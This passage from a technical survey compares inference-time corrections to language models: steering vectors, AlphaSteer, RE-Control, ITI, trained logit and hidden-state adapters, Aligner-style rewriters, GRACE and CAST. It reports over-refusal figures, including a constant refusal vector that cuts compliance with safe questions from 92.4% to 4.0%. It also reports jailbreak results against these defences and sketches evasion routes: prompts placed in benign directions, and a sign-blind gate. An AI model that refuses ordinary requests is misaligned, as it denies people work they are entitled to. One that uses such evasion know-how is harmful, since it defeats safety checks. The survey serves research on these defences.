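An operator would have to estimate b from tests, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. If b is actually 0.3, an operator who estimates it at 0.15 would choose a strength of 2 and lose the whole benefit, while one who estimates it at 0.6 would choose 0.5 and keep three-quarters of the benefit. The value of b also depends on how many lost correct answers the operator judges one avoided harmful response to be worth. If each lost answer counts double, b doubles and the best strength falls by half.

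The formula implies that some positive strength is always worthwhile because it assumes the loss has no linear part. If the vector also lowers helpfulness by c·s, the best strength becomes (a − c)/(2b). With c = 0.3, the best strength is 0.5 and the net benefit is 0.075, a quarter of the benefit without the linear loss. Once c reaches 0.6, it is best not to steer. A linear loss is a realistic possibility, since every method in *SteeringSafety* (2025) substantially changed safety-related behaviours other than its target.

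### Corrections that vanish on benign inputs

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a likely source of linear losses. A refusal vector pushes "How to kill a Python process?" in the same direction as a real threat. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, added a constant refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the model's compliance with safe questions of this kind fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. They then designed a module whose correction should be close to zero for any benign request:

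h′ = h + s·Δh

The matrix Δ has to give zero for benign hidden states and the refusal vector r for harmful ones. At each layer that they steer, Sheng and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They run the host on about 14,000 benign prompts and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
2. They look for directions in which these states have little or no extent. Such directions form the null space of the samples.
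3. They construct a projection P, which keeps the part of a hidden state that lies along the null space and removes the rest.
4. They run the host on 2,000 harmful prompts and fit a matrix M so that M·P·h comes close to r, with a penalty on large entries. The product M·P is Δ.

If H is the matrix with one benign state per column, the second step can use HHᵀ, a smaller square matrix with the same null space as Hᵀ, instead of analysing every sample separately. When xᵀHHᵀ = 0, the squared length of Hᵀx is also zero, so x is perpendicular to every sample. But real benign states extend at least slightly in most directions, so Sheng and colleagues usually treat the 60% of directions in which the states extend least as empty. The correction for sampled prompts is therefore small instead of exactly zero.

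Because every harmful sample has the same target r, the fitted matrix always outputs r multiplied by a single number, w·h, where w is a fixed list of weights. In the general formula for correction modules, f is the constant r and the gate is g(h) = w·h. The gate measures how far the state h extends along certain directions that the benign samples do not occupy, rather than measuring harm directly.

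### A case in three dimensions

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and the benign samples are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). They span the plane of the first two axes. The only empty direction is the third axis, so P keeps the third number and sets the other two to zero. The harmful sample is (1, 1, 2), and the refusal vector is r = (4, −2, 0).

The projection reduces the harmful sample to (0, 0, 2). To turn this into r, the third column of M must be (2, −1, 0). Its other columns don't matter, because P removes the numbers that they would multiply. Without the penalty on large entries, Δh is therefore the third number of h times (2, −1, 0). At s = 1 the module makes these corrections:

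| Input | Hidden state | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled benign request | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sampled harmful request | (1, 1, 2) | (4, −2, 0) |
| New benign request, close to the samples | (2, 1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5, 0) |
| New benign request, far from the samples | (0, 1, 3) | (6, −3, 0) |
| New harmful request in the benign plane | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The mathematical guarantee covers the two benign samples and any weighted sum of them, such as (3, 4, 0), but not benign requests with a component outside their plane. Of the two such requests, the one close to the samples receives a quarter of the full refusal push, and the one far from them receives one and a half times the harmful sample's push. The harmful request inside the plane receives no push. A state with a negative third number would move away from refusal.

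### How well the samples represent benign requests

The conclusion that AlphaSteer leaves benign requests alone thus depends on whether the samples represent such requests. Sheng and colleagues tested this on three host models. They measured the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that each version blocked, and its average score on four tests of usefulness. The tests covered general instructions, safe questions that sound unsafe, and two sets of mathematics problems.

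| Host | Correction | Jailbreaks blocked | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0% | 67.1 |
| | Constant refusal vector | 100% | 29.1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6% | 77.6 |
| | Constant refusal vector | 100% | 19.7 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| | Constant refusal vector | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 62.4 |

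On these tests AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the host's usefulness and most of the refusal vector's protection. As the theory predicts, the result depended on the size of the benign sample. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, usefulness on Llama fell from 67.3 to 52.9. With 1,000 prompts it fell further, while the share of blocked jailbreaks rose to 99.7%. A smaller sample makes more directions look empty, so the module pushes more ordinary requests toward refusal and starts to resemble a constant vector. Sheng and colleagues saw the same effect when they raised the share of directions counted as empty from 60% to 99%. Blocked jailbreaks increased from 91.9% to 98.8%, and usefulness dropped to 42.1.

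They also removed all the mathematics problems from the benign sample to see whether the module would damage an unfamiliar subject. Accuracy barely changed on Llama and Gemma, and on Qwen it fell from 95% to 91% on 100 grade-school problems. This is encouraging, but mathematics was not very unfamiliar. Even without those problems in the sample, on average 92% of the squared length of the mathematics activations lay within the main benign directions, compared with 97% when they were included.

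High coverage alone doesn't guarantee a small correction. In the three-dimensional case, the vector (2, 1, 0.5) has 95% of its squared length inside the benign plane and still receives a quarter of the refusal push. Sheng and colleagues measured the corrections directly and found them much smaller for benign prompts than for harmful ones. However, the benign samples came only from the last token of each prompt, so the derivation doesn't cover hidden states at other positions or later in the response.

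Linearity also matters because when a benign state has a small component outside the sampled directions, a linear Δ produces a correction proportional to that component, while a nonlinear network can produce a larger one. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear fit with a two-layer network, it blocked slightly more jailbreaks on Llama (93.4%) but reduced usefulness to 56.1. They suspect overfitting, which would be consistent with this explanation.

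Tests of AlphaSteer at different strengths are also relevant to the linear gain that Wolf and colleagues derived. Against one version of FlipAttack, which disguises requests by reversing characters or words, AlphaSteer blocked nothing up to a strength of 0.3. It blocked 2% at 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. These results can fit an S-shaped curve but not a straight line, so estimating *a* from the weaker settings would have led to the conclusion that the module was useless against this attack.

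An attacker might also search for harmful prompts whose hidden states lie in the benign directions, where the correction disappears. Sheng and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak search with full access to the module. After 200 optimization steps, AlphaSteer still blocked 95.5% of attempts, compared with 79.5% for the constant vector and 57.5% for the host alone. They optimized the prompts to make the host comply, not specifically to lie in the benign directions, so an attack that targets those directions could succeed more often.

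*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports less favourable results from its own implementation of AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer had worse trade-offs between steering and general knowledge on three models, with the largest decline on Qwen 2.5 7B, the model on which Sheng and colleagues reported almost no loss.

### Editing hidden states with a value function

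Kong and colleagues designed RE-Control, presented in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024), to take account of how the rest of the response might turn out, which neither a constant vector nor AlphaSteer does. They drew on control theory, the mathematics of guiding a system towards a goal while it runs. Here the language model is the system, its hidden states describe its current condition, and each new token moves it one step forward. A controller can add to the hidden state at every step.

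To choose the addition, the controller uses a value function V(h), a small network that estimates from the current hidden state how good the finished response will be. A reward model, which scores finished responses, supplies the training signal. During generation, the controller calculates the gradient ∇V(h), the direction in which the estimate rises fastest, and moves the hidden state a short way along it:

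h ← h + η·∇V(h)

It repeats this update a set number of times before the host produces the next token. The value function itself stays fixed during generation.

A state consisting of a single number h shows how the step size η affects the result. Suppose V(h) = 4 − (h − 3)², which peaks at h = 3, and the state starts at h = 1, where V = 0 and the gradient is 4. With η = 0.1, the first update moves the state to 1.4 and raises V to 1.44, and the second moves it to 1.72 and raises V to 2.36. With η = 1, the first update moves the state past the peak to 5, where V is 0 again, and the second returns it to 1. With η = 1.2, the first update moves the state to 5.8 and lowers V to −3.84. The argument for gradient steps therefore relies on small changes, since the gradient describes V accurately only near the current state.

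If V were linear, V(h) = w·h, its gradient would be w everywhere, so n updates would add n·η·w to every hidden state. This is the same as adding a steering vector w with strength n·η. The method's advantage over a fixed steering vector therefore comes from the curvature of V, which lets the direction and size of the correction depend on the state. For example, a good state near a peak of V gets a smaller correction than a worse state on a slope.

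The value function must also be accurate at the states the controller creates. If it was trained on the host's unedited responses, large updates can lead to states unlike any in its training data, where V may be high even though the text is bad. Brown and colleagues kept retraining their content classifier to limit the same problem. With a fixed V, the main protection is to keep both η and the number of updates small, which also weakens the correction.

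*Pref-CTRL* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, trains the value function with preferences between pairs of responses and reports consistently better results than RE-Control. It lists as a limitation that someone still has to tune the size and number of the updates with care, and that the best settings may differ between domains. The experiments used only single-turn prompts, so they do not show whether the edits remain safe over a long conversation.

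Changing the search's goal can also restrain it. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) samples from the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback would ideally produce, which weights the host's own probabilities by reward. It does this through many small, partly random steps instead of moving towards the highest estimated value. A high-reward response is therefore still unlikely to be sampled if it was extremely improbable under the host.

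## Experiments on correcting wrong and unwanted answers

Only experiments can show whether a correction improves a host's answers, though mathematical results can describe how far it moves the outputs. Researchers have tested modules that write between layers, at the logits or on finished text. They have rarely varied where the module writes while keeping the host, training data and test the same, so scores for the different places are hard to compare.

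### Shifting attention heads towards true answers

A model's activations can differ measurably between true and false statements, yet the model can still write a false one. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful. Its method, ITI, changes the outputs of attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention block and each copy different information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer.

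1. The researchers took TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired the questions with true and false answers to get 5,918 labelled examples.
2. They ran the host on each example and recorded every head's output at the last token.
3. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best one, in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time on examples outside its training set.
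4. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
5. For each selected head, they subtracted its average output for false answers from its average output for true ones. The result gives the head's "truthful" direction, θ.

During generation, the system changes the output x of each selected head at every new token:

x′ = x + α·σ·θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the strength. The team chose an α of 15, which moves the output along θ by 15 standard deviations, or by 3 if σ is 0.2. ITI therefore makes a very large change to a few heads. Changing all the heads worked less well, even at the best strength for doing so. Because α, σ and θ stay the same for every input, ITI amounts to a steering vector for each layer, and an engineer can store it in the host's biases.

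The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" could otherwise get a perfect score. ITI raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% on LLaMA-7B and from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Using a random direction instead barely changed the LLaMA-7B score, so the gain came from the chosen direction and not from disturbing the heads. On LLaMA-7B, putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt gave a higher score than ITI, 49.5%, and combining the two methods gave 51.4%.

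On Vicuna, another instruction-trained LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its average loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means it gave the actual next token roughly half as much probability as before.

### Later tests of ITI

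The gains did not carry over reliably to newer models. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran ITI on six chat models, and the TruthfulQA score rose on two and fell on four.

| Year of test | Host | Host alone | With ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| 2023 | Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| 2023 | Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% |
| 2025 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.6% | 43.1% |
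| 2025 | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.8% | 47.4% |
| 2025 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| 2025 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| 2025 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| 2025 | Gemma-2-9B-it | 58.3% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and ITI is sensitive to its settings, so the losses they measured may overstate the problem. The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. In their test, GPT-4 rated 89.5% of the answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat with ITI as informative. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to score the same model with ITI and found an average informativeness of 27.8%. That paper nevertheless describes ITI's effect as "modest gains", whereas the 2025 test found a small loss.

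The format of the test may matter even more. When Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA directions to other question sets, scores rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. In these tests the host only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write its own answers, ITI lowered the combined score from 50.4% to 38.1% on Natural Questions and from 55.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA. The hosts also differed, so format may not be the only cause. But *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found similar disagreements between formats with the host held constant. A steering vector for refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in free text, while a vector for sycophancy did the opposite.

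*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI made truthful continuations of 50 prompts more probable and false ones less probable. However, the truthful continuations were already more probable than the false ones without ITI in nearly all cases, so most of these shifts would not have changed an answer from false to true.

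TruthfulQA may also be an unusually suitable test for a fixed direction. Many of its questions have a popular wrong answer, and a general shift away from popular claims can help with all of them. A fixed vector can't supply a different missing fact for each question, which could help explain the results of *Detection Without Correction* (2026). In that paper, Roy, Misra and colleagues tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA questions. They computed a direction from the difference between right and wrong answers and added it at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a single wrong answer. Their intervention was much narrower than ITI, since it changed one layer at one position, and their probes separated right from wrong answers only moderately well. The experiment shows that a direction that helps detect errors doesn't necessarily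 correct them, but it doesn't rule out that broader interventions could work.

Results also depend on the amount of data and the strength of the correction. Two newer methods in *LinEAS* (2025) raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by up to almost 5 percentage points with 1,024 samples. With only 32, one of them made two Qwen models less accurate than they were without it. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that ITI can spoil answers that were already correct because it applies the same strength to every answer.

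### A trained module at the logits

Kishore trained a module on a host's mistakes instead of computing a fixed direction. The host was Gemma 4 E2B, and the module acts after all of the host's layers:

corrected logits = host logits + g·W_up·GELU(W_down·h)

Here h is the final hidden state, and GELU is a smooth version of the function that sets negative values to zero. The module has rank 128 and about 34 million parameters. The gate g is a single learned number that starts near zero. It is the same for every input, so only the two matrices and GELU can make the module act more strongly on some inputs than on others.

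The training file contains 83,400 pairs of correct and wrong answers to 17,810 different prompts. They cover facts, arithmetic and "implicit-goal reasoning", where the user's purpose has to be inferred. Training has two stages:

1. For 2,000 steps, supervised training makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable. Certain key tokens count four times as much as others, and the marker that ends the answer counts five times as much. The KL penalty applies during this stage.
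2. For 500 steps, DPO continues the training. The learning rate is much lower, and Kishore describes no KL penalty for this stage.

The main test was a 60-question exam, and a second version reworded those questions into 120. An answer counted as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in it. Kishore also checked for side effects with MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no reading questions) and eight "car-wash" questions. The comparison method was a LoRA with 6.6 million parameters across eight layers of the host.

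| Version | Exam | Reworded exam | MMLU | BoolQ | Car-wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 7/60 | Not measured | 125/200 | 144/200 | 6/8 |
| Logit module | 32/60 | 52/120 | 125/200 | 144/200 | 6/8 |
| LoRA | 50/60 | 93/120 | 64/200 | 110/200 | 0/8 |
| Layer 4 module, no DPO | 18/60 | 34/120 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Layer 7 module, no DPO | 30/60 | 67/120 | 4/6 | Not reported | Not reported |
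| Layer 7 module with DPO | 30/60 | 66/120 | 13% (30 questions) | Same answer every time | Not reported |

The host scores 62.5% on MMLU. In the released result files, the 72.0% sometimes listed as its MMLU baseline is its BoolQ score.

The LoRA corrected far more answers than the logit module but cut the host's MMLU score by about half. The much smaller between-layer module at layer 7 nearly matched the logit module on the exam. Adding DPO to it produced no more correct answers, its MMLU score fell to 13%, and it gave the same answer to every BoolQ question. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, so the host with this module showed no sign of its earlier knowledge on this small sample.

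Two attempts to improve the logit module failed. A version that read hidden states from several layers got 24 of the 60 questions right, and one trained for 5,000 supervised steps and 2,000 DPO steps got 32, the same as the original module. Generation is also slow, at about a second per token on a laptop chip.

### Problems with the Gemma 4 results

Kishore says that the module "corrects 53.3% of base-model errors", but 53.3% is its final score on the exam. The host alone got seven questions right and 53 wrong. If the module kept all seven correct answers, it fixed 25 errors, or 47%. If it got all seven of those questions wrong, it fixed 32 errors, or 60%. The corresponding range for the LoRA is 81% to 94%. Only a question-by-question comparison could narrow these ranges. For the reworded exam, even the improvement is unknown, because nobody tested the host without a module.

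Kishore acknowledges that all 60 exam questions were in the training file. The reworded version mostly added phrases such as "Can you answer:" to the same questions, so neither exam tests whether the module can correct an unfamiliar kind of error.

However, the module may not have trained on every question in the file. With eight rows per step, 2,000 steps use at most 16,000 rows, which is fewer than the number of different prompts. The module could therefore have failed some exam questions because it never saw their answers in the first stage. But the longer run covered up to 40,000 rows and scored the same, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation.

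The scoring rule could also inflate the results. If the expected answer is "12", then "112" contains it, as does a response that lists "12" among several possible answers. This would affect all versions of the model, but not necessarily equally.

The evidence that the logit module has no side effects is that the host got the same total scores on three tests with and without it. The totals could match even if some answers changed, since a few gains could cancel a few losses. They would also match if the test script had failed to switch the module on. Kishore kept the result files but not the script, so outsiders can't rule this out from the released material. The most likely explanation is still that the module changed few or no answers. On a fourth test, HellaSwag, a scoring bug gave both versions 0 out of 200.

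The comparison with LoRA also doesn't isolate the effect of where the correction is applied. The LoRA trained for 3,000 supervised and 600 DPO steps, had a fifth as many parameters as the logit module, and changed weight matrices in eight layers. Kishore describes the logit module's KL penalty in detail but mentions none for the LoRA. If the LoRA had no penalty, it could move much further from the host's behaviour, which could explain both its better exam score and its losses elsewhere.

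The paper's claim that the KL penalty is essential has a similar weakness. Correct answers fell from 32 to 21 in a run that lowered the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.01, but that run also doubled the rank to 256 and quadrupled the number of DPO steps. Kishore cautions that any of these changes could be responsible.

For the between-layer experiments, Kishore kept logs only for the layer 7 run without DPO. The logs for layer 4 and for the collapse after DPO are gone, as are all the trained between-layer modules. Each result comes from a single run. The paper's claim that no alternative exceeded the logit module is true only of the original exam. On the reworded exam, the layer 7 module got 67 of 120 questions right and the logit module got 52.

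### Hidden state or logits

An experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 models led to almost the opposite conclusion about where to attach a module. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) used an adapter with 786,432 parameters to try to correct answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The adapter changes the hidden state after the last layer, just before the unembedding.

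The test set contained 31 true statements, each with false alternatives that matched official narratives. For each one, Sanchez computed a margin:

margin = log P(true statement) − log P(most probable false alternative)

A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true statement. Qwen3-8B's margin was +17.96 for a neutral statement that the government sent troops against protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989, but −17.56 for a statement that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. The margin was positive for eight of nine neutral statements but only one of five that Sanchez classed as provocative.

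Sanchez interprets this as knowledge that the model suppresses. But the neutral and provocative statements assert different facts, and the model may have learned some of them less well. The margin also sums the log-probabilities of all tokens without correcting for length, which puts longer statements at a disadvantage.

The adapter trained on 15 statements and learned all of them. On the other 16, it produced a positive margin for 11% to 39% on average, depending on the model's size and the adapter's design. Sanchez compares this with 6.5% without an adapter. But Qwen3-8B alone had passed 14 of the 31 statements (45%) in normal operation, and a random 16 of them should have a similar pass rate. One possible reason is that the experiment computed scores from the model's input embeddings, which may differ from its unembedding. If 45% is the right baseline, the adapter made Qwen3-8B worse on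 unfamiliar statements.

The evidence that the adapter preserves other knowledge is also weak. The adapter caused no losses on ten general facts, but those facts were part of its training objective.

To test generation, Sanchez attached the adapter to Qwen3-14B-Instruct. The text was incoherent when the adapter changed the hidden states at all positions, but coherent when it changed only the latest position. On three political questions, Sanchez judged the coherent text more factual than the model's text without the adapter. The judgement about Xinjiang is debatable because the revised answer added references to "counter-terrorism" and official statements, which are part of the Chinese government's own account.

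The paper attributes the incoherent text to errors that accumulated in the stored results that attention reuses for later tokens. In a standard transformer, a module after the last layer can't cause this, because no later layer reads the hidden state it changes and only the scores at the latest position determine the next token. The two versions should have produced the same text, so the difference suggests that the code does something the paper doesn't describe.

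A separate adapter that worked directly on the logits produced only repetitive text. Sanchez concludes that hidden states are the correct level for such corrections, but the Gemma 4 module generated usable answers with a correction at the logits. The distinction is also smaller than it sounds. If W_U is the unembedding and we leave out rescaling, then

W_U·(h + f(h)) = W_U·h + W_U·f(h)

Changing the final hidden state therefore changes the logits, but only in ways the host's unembedding allows. The Gemma 4 module has no such restriction but needs many more parameters. It was also trained on thousands of times more data than the 15 statements used for Qwen3, and this difference may matter more than where each module makes its change.

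Sanchez also reports that steering vectors corrected none of five censorship-related facts at any of 30 settings, while an adapter corrected all five. The adapter was trained on those five facts, so its success shows that it could memorize them. Earlier versions of the project reported that adapters failed too, until Sanchez found that a programming error had silently kept them from learning anything. Such an error can easily be mistaken for a limit of the place where the module attaches.

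### Reading in one place and writing in another

The layer a module reads from can matter even when the place it writes to stays the same. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) used hidden states from a single layer to correct the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Its module estimates how far each probability is from its ideal value, 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and adds the estimated difference.

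Suppose the host gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2, and the module estimates corrections of −0.2, +0.25 and −0.05. At full strength, the new probabilities are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15, so Canberra becomes the answer. If a correction makes a probability negative, the system sets it to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

On three 7-billion-parameter models, CORAL improved accuracy by an average of 10% and halved the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, Miao and colleagues trained a separate module for each layer. The modules that read from layers 17 to 21 worked best, while those that read from layers 0 to 6 made the model less accurate than it was without one. All the modules wrote to the same place, so the difference must come from the information available at each layer. This could also explain part of the gap between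 layers 4 and 7 in Gemma 4, where the module read from and wrote to the same layer.

The method works only when the possible answers are known in advance, because the host has to process each option separately. It can't correct a free-text answer while the host is generating it.

### Rewriting the host's text

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a second language model to rewrite the host's answers without changing the host's internals. The second model reads the user's question and the host's draft, then writes a new version. It has 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters, so it is small only compared with a much larger host.

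To create the training data, the team collected draft answers from several open models. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised them to be more helpful, harmless and honest, and left good drafts unchanged. Training minimized

−log P(revised answer | question, draft)

Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to copy drafts word for word, which improved its later performance. Adding or subtracting a steering vector inside the finished corrector shifted its behaviour between copying the draft and revising it heavily.

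The same correctors were tested on 11 host models. The 7-billion-parameter corrector improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The abstract's much higher helpfulness figure, 68.9%, is the average for two other tests, on empathy and reasoning. For GPT-4, helpfulness improved by 17.5% and harmlessness by 26.9%.

Factual accuracy improved much less. On TruthfulQA, the same corrector raised results by 4.0% on average. Alpaca-7B, a weaker host, gained 11.8%, while GPT-4's result fell by 1.2%. A corrector can make an answer kinder or safer using what is already in the draft, but to fix a factual error it must supply the correct fact. A corrector with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned many facts that GPT-4 gets wrong.

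Rewriting also had drawbacks for some host models. On questions from the HarmfulQA dataset, the 7-billion-parameter corrector made Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers 4.1% more harmless but 6.6% less helpful.

*Aligner* corrects an answer only after the host has finished it, so the host can't build on the corrections. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time. The host writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the host continues from the corrected text. If the corrector fixes an arithmetic mistake in the second step of a solution, the host can use the right number in the third.

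Lou and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the corrected answers with the host's own, and computed a net win rate:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 draws, this gives 20%. A result of 41.2% therefore doesn't mean the answers became 41.2% more helpful. GPT-4 had also helped write the corrections in the training data, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

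The main result for Llama-2-70B-Chat with a 2-billion-parameter corrector is 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, both from round 7 of the correction process. In six of the seven earlier rounds, GPT-4 judged the corrected answers more harmful than the host's. Round 3 gave 76.1% for helpfulness and 9.7% for harmlessness, and by round 10 helpfulness had fallen to 9.9%. The result therefore depends heavily on when correction stops, though Lou and colleagues attribute some of the fluctuation to unstable evaluation.

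The mathematics results are easier to interpret because the problems have definite answers. On 700 problems, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 11.3. A 2-billion-parameter corrector raised the smaller model's accuracy by 6.1 points. Accuracy increased with the number of rounds, though this may partly be because the answers became long enough to reach a final result.

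In another version, the corrector fixed a few sentences and then wrote the rest of the solution itself. This version outperformed the host after one round of correction, while the standard version needed four or six. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the corrector's own mathematical ability rather than from drawing out ability the host already has. Having the corrector solve the problems without seeing a draft would help test this.

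### What the place of attachment seems to change

The closest comparison between two module positions comes from Gemma 4 after both training stages. The layer 7 and logit modules shared a host, a set of examples and a nearly identical design. The layer 7 module got 30 exam questions right and the logit module got 32. DPO did not change the host's MMLU score with the logit module, but it left the host unable to do the test with the layer 7 module. This suggests that position affects how much a module can be trained before it damages the host more than it affects how many familiar errors the module can correct. A change at layer 7 reaches every later layer and, through attention, later tokens, while a change at the logits affects later tokens only through the generated text.

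Even this comparison leaves other explanations open. The logit module had 21 times as many parameters, and Kishore tried only one set of DPO settings at layer 7. A lower learning rate or a KL penalty during DPO might have prevented the collapse. The LoRA also wrote inside the host and went through DPO, but we don't have its scores from before that stage, so we can't tell whether DPO caused its losses too.

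In the other experiments, the source of the correction varies along with the place where it is applied. ITI uses a fixed direction, the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 modules learned particular answers, and the text correctors are language models with knowledge of their own. A text corrector's success on a weak host may reflect that knowledge, and ITI's failure on trivia may reflect the limits of a fixed direction. Neither result is much evidence about whether it is better to intervene in hidden states or in finished text.

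A fairer experiment would train modules of equal size on the same examples, with the same losses, and vary only where they make their changes. It would test them on facts absent from the training data, and count the errors each module fixed separately from the correct answers it made wrong. Text correctors can't be made that small, so the nearest equivalent is to train one on the same examples and compare its rewritten answers with those it gives on its own.

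## Experiments on modules that act only when a detector fires

A correction that applies to every input can harm inputs that don't need it. In the AlphaSteer tests, for example, a constant refusal vector made Llama refuse nearly all safe questions that sound dangerous. Developers add a gate to limit this harm. AlphaSteer builds the gate into the correction through its null-space projection, while most other designs use a separate detector to switch the correction on.

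The benefit depends on how often the detector is wrong. If that vector had acted on only a random 5% of the safe questions, compliance would have fallen from 92.4% to 0.95 × 92.4% + 0.05 × 4.0%, or about 88%. When the detector misses a harmful request, the user gets whatever the host would have written without the module. Errors are rarely random. A detector can misfire on an entire subject, and an attacker can search for requests that it misses.

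### Corrections tied to remembered errors

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes a module that fixes a deployed model's errors one at a time. The module, GRACE, sits at one layer and keeps a list of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model made an error. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, trained for 100 steps to make the model produce the right answer. If a new activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored value. Otherwise the layer runs as usual.

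Nobody trains this gate separately, because GRACE adjusts the radii as errors arrive. Suppose the first key lies at 0 on a line and new entries start with a radius of 1:

- If the next error lies at 5, GRACE adds a separate entry.
- If it lies at 1.5 and needs the same answer, GRACE enlarges the first radius from 1 to 2.
- If it lies at 1.5 and needs a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and gives both a radius of 0.75, half the distance between them.

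A larger starting radius lets a fix cover more rewordings of the same question, but it also catches more unrelated inputs.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to correct 1,000 answers from T5, a small Google model. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, rose from 0.31 to 0.96 on the corrected questions and fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on the same errors resulted in scores of 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on ordinary ones. GRACE needed only 137 entries for the 1,000 corrections, so many entries covered several questions.

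GRACE showed limits on two other host models. It raised the accuracy of a BERT model that classified US Supreme Court cases from 0.55 to 0.82 on a stream of newer cases, but lowered its accuracy on older cases from 0.99 to 0.81. With GPT-2-XL, it greatly improved predictions of corrected biographical sentences and left predictions of web text almost unchanged. However, GRACE stored 1,341 entries for 1,392 corrections, so most entries fixed only one sentence. These experiments covered facts and classification, and did not measure unsafe outputs or over-refusal.

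### A switch based on similarity

A gate has to detect a category of harmful request in order to refuse examples that nobody has recorded in advance. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, which uses one vector to detect the category and another to cause the refusal.

1. The researchers run the host on 4,050 machine-generated harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, and average the hidden states over each prompt's tokens.
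2. At each layer, they centre these averages and find the direction in which they vary most. This direction becomes the condition vector c.
3. They search for the layer, threshold θ and direction of comparison (above or below θ) that best separate the two groups.
4. When a new prompt meets the condition, the system adds a refusal vector to the hidden states.

The gate opens fully when the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and its projection onto c (the part of h that lies along c) exceeds a threshold, and otherwise stays closed. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so the gate opens if the threshold is 0.5.

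This measure ignores sign. The state (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, although it points away from c, so a prompt with the opposite of the "harmful" pattern could open the gate too. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply the tanh function to the projection, but this does not restore the sign.

An operator can combine conditions, for example to refuse both adult content and social stereotypes, or reverse one to refuse everything except legal questions. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which used the official code, CAST checks the condition only while the host processes the prompt. It would therefore miss an answer that becomes harmful partway through. In Lee and colleagues' own description, however, generated text can also trigger the condition.

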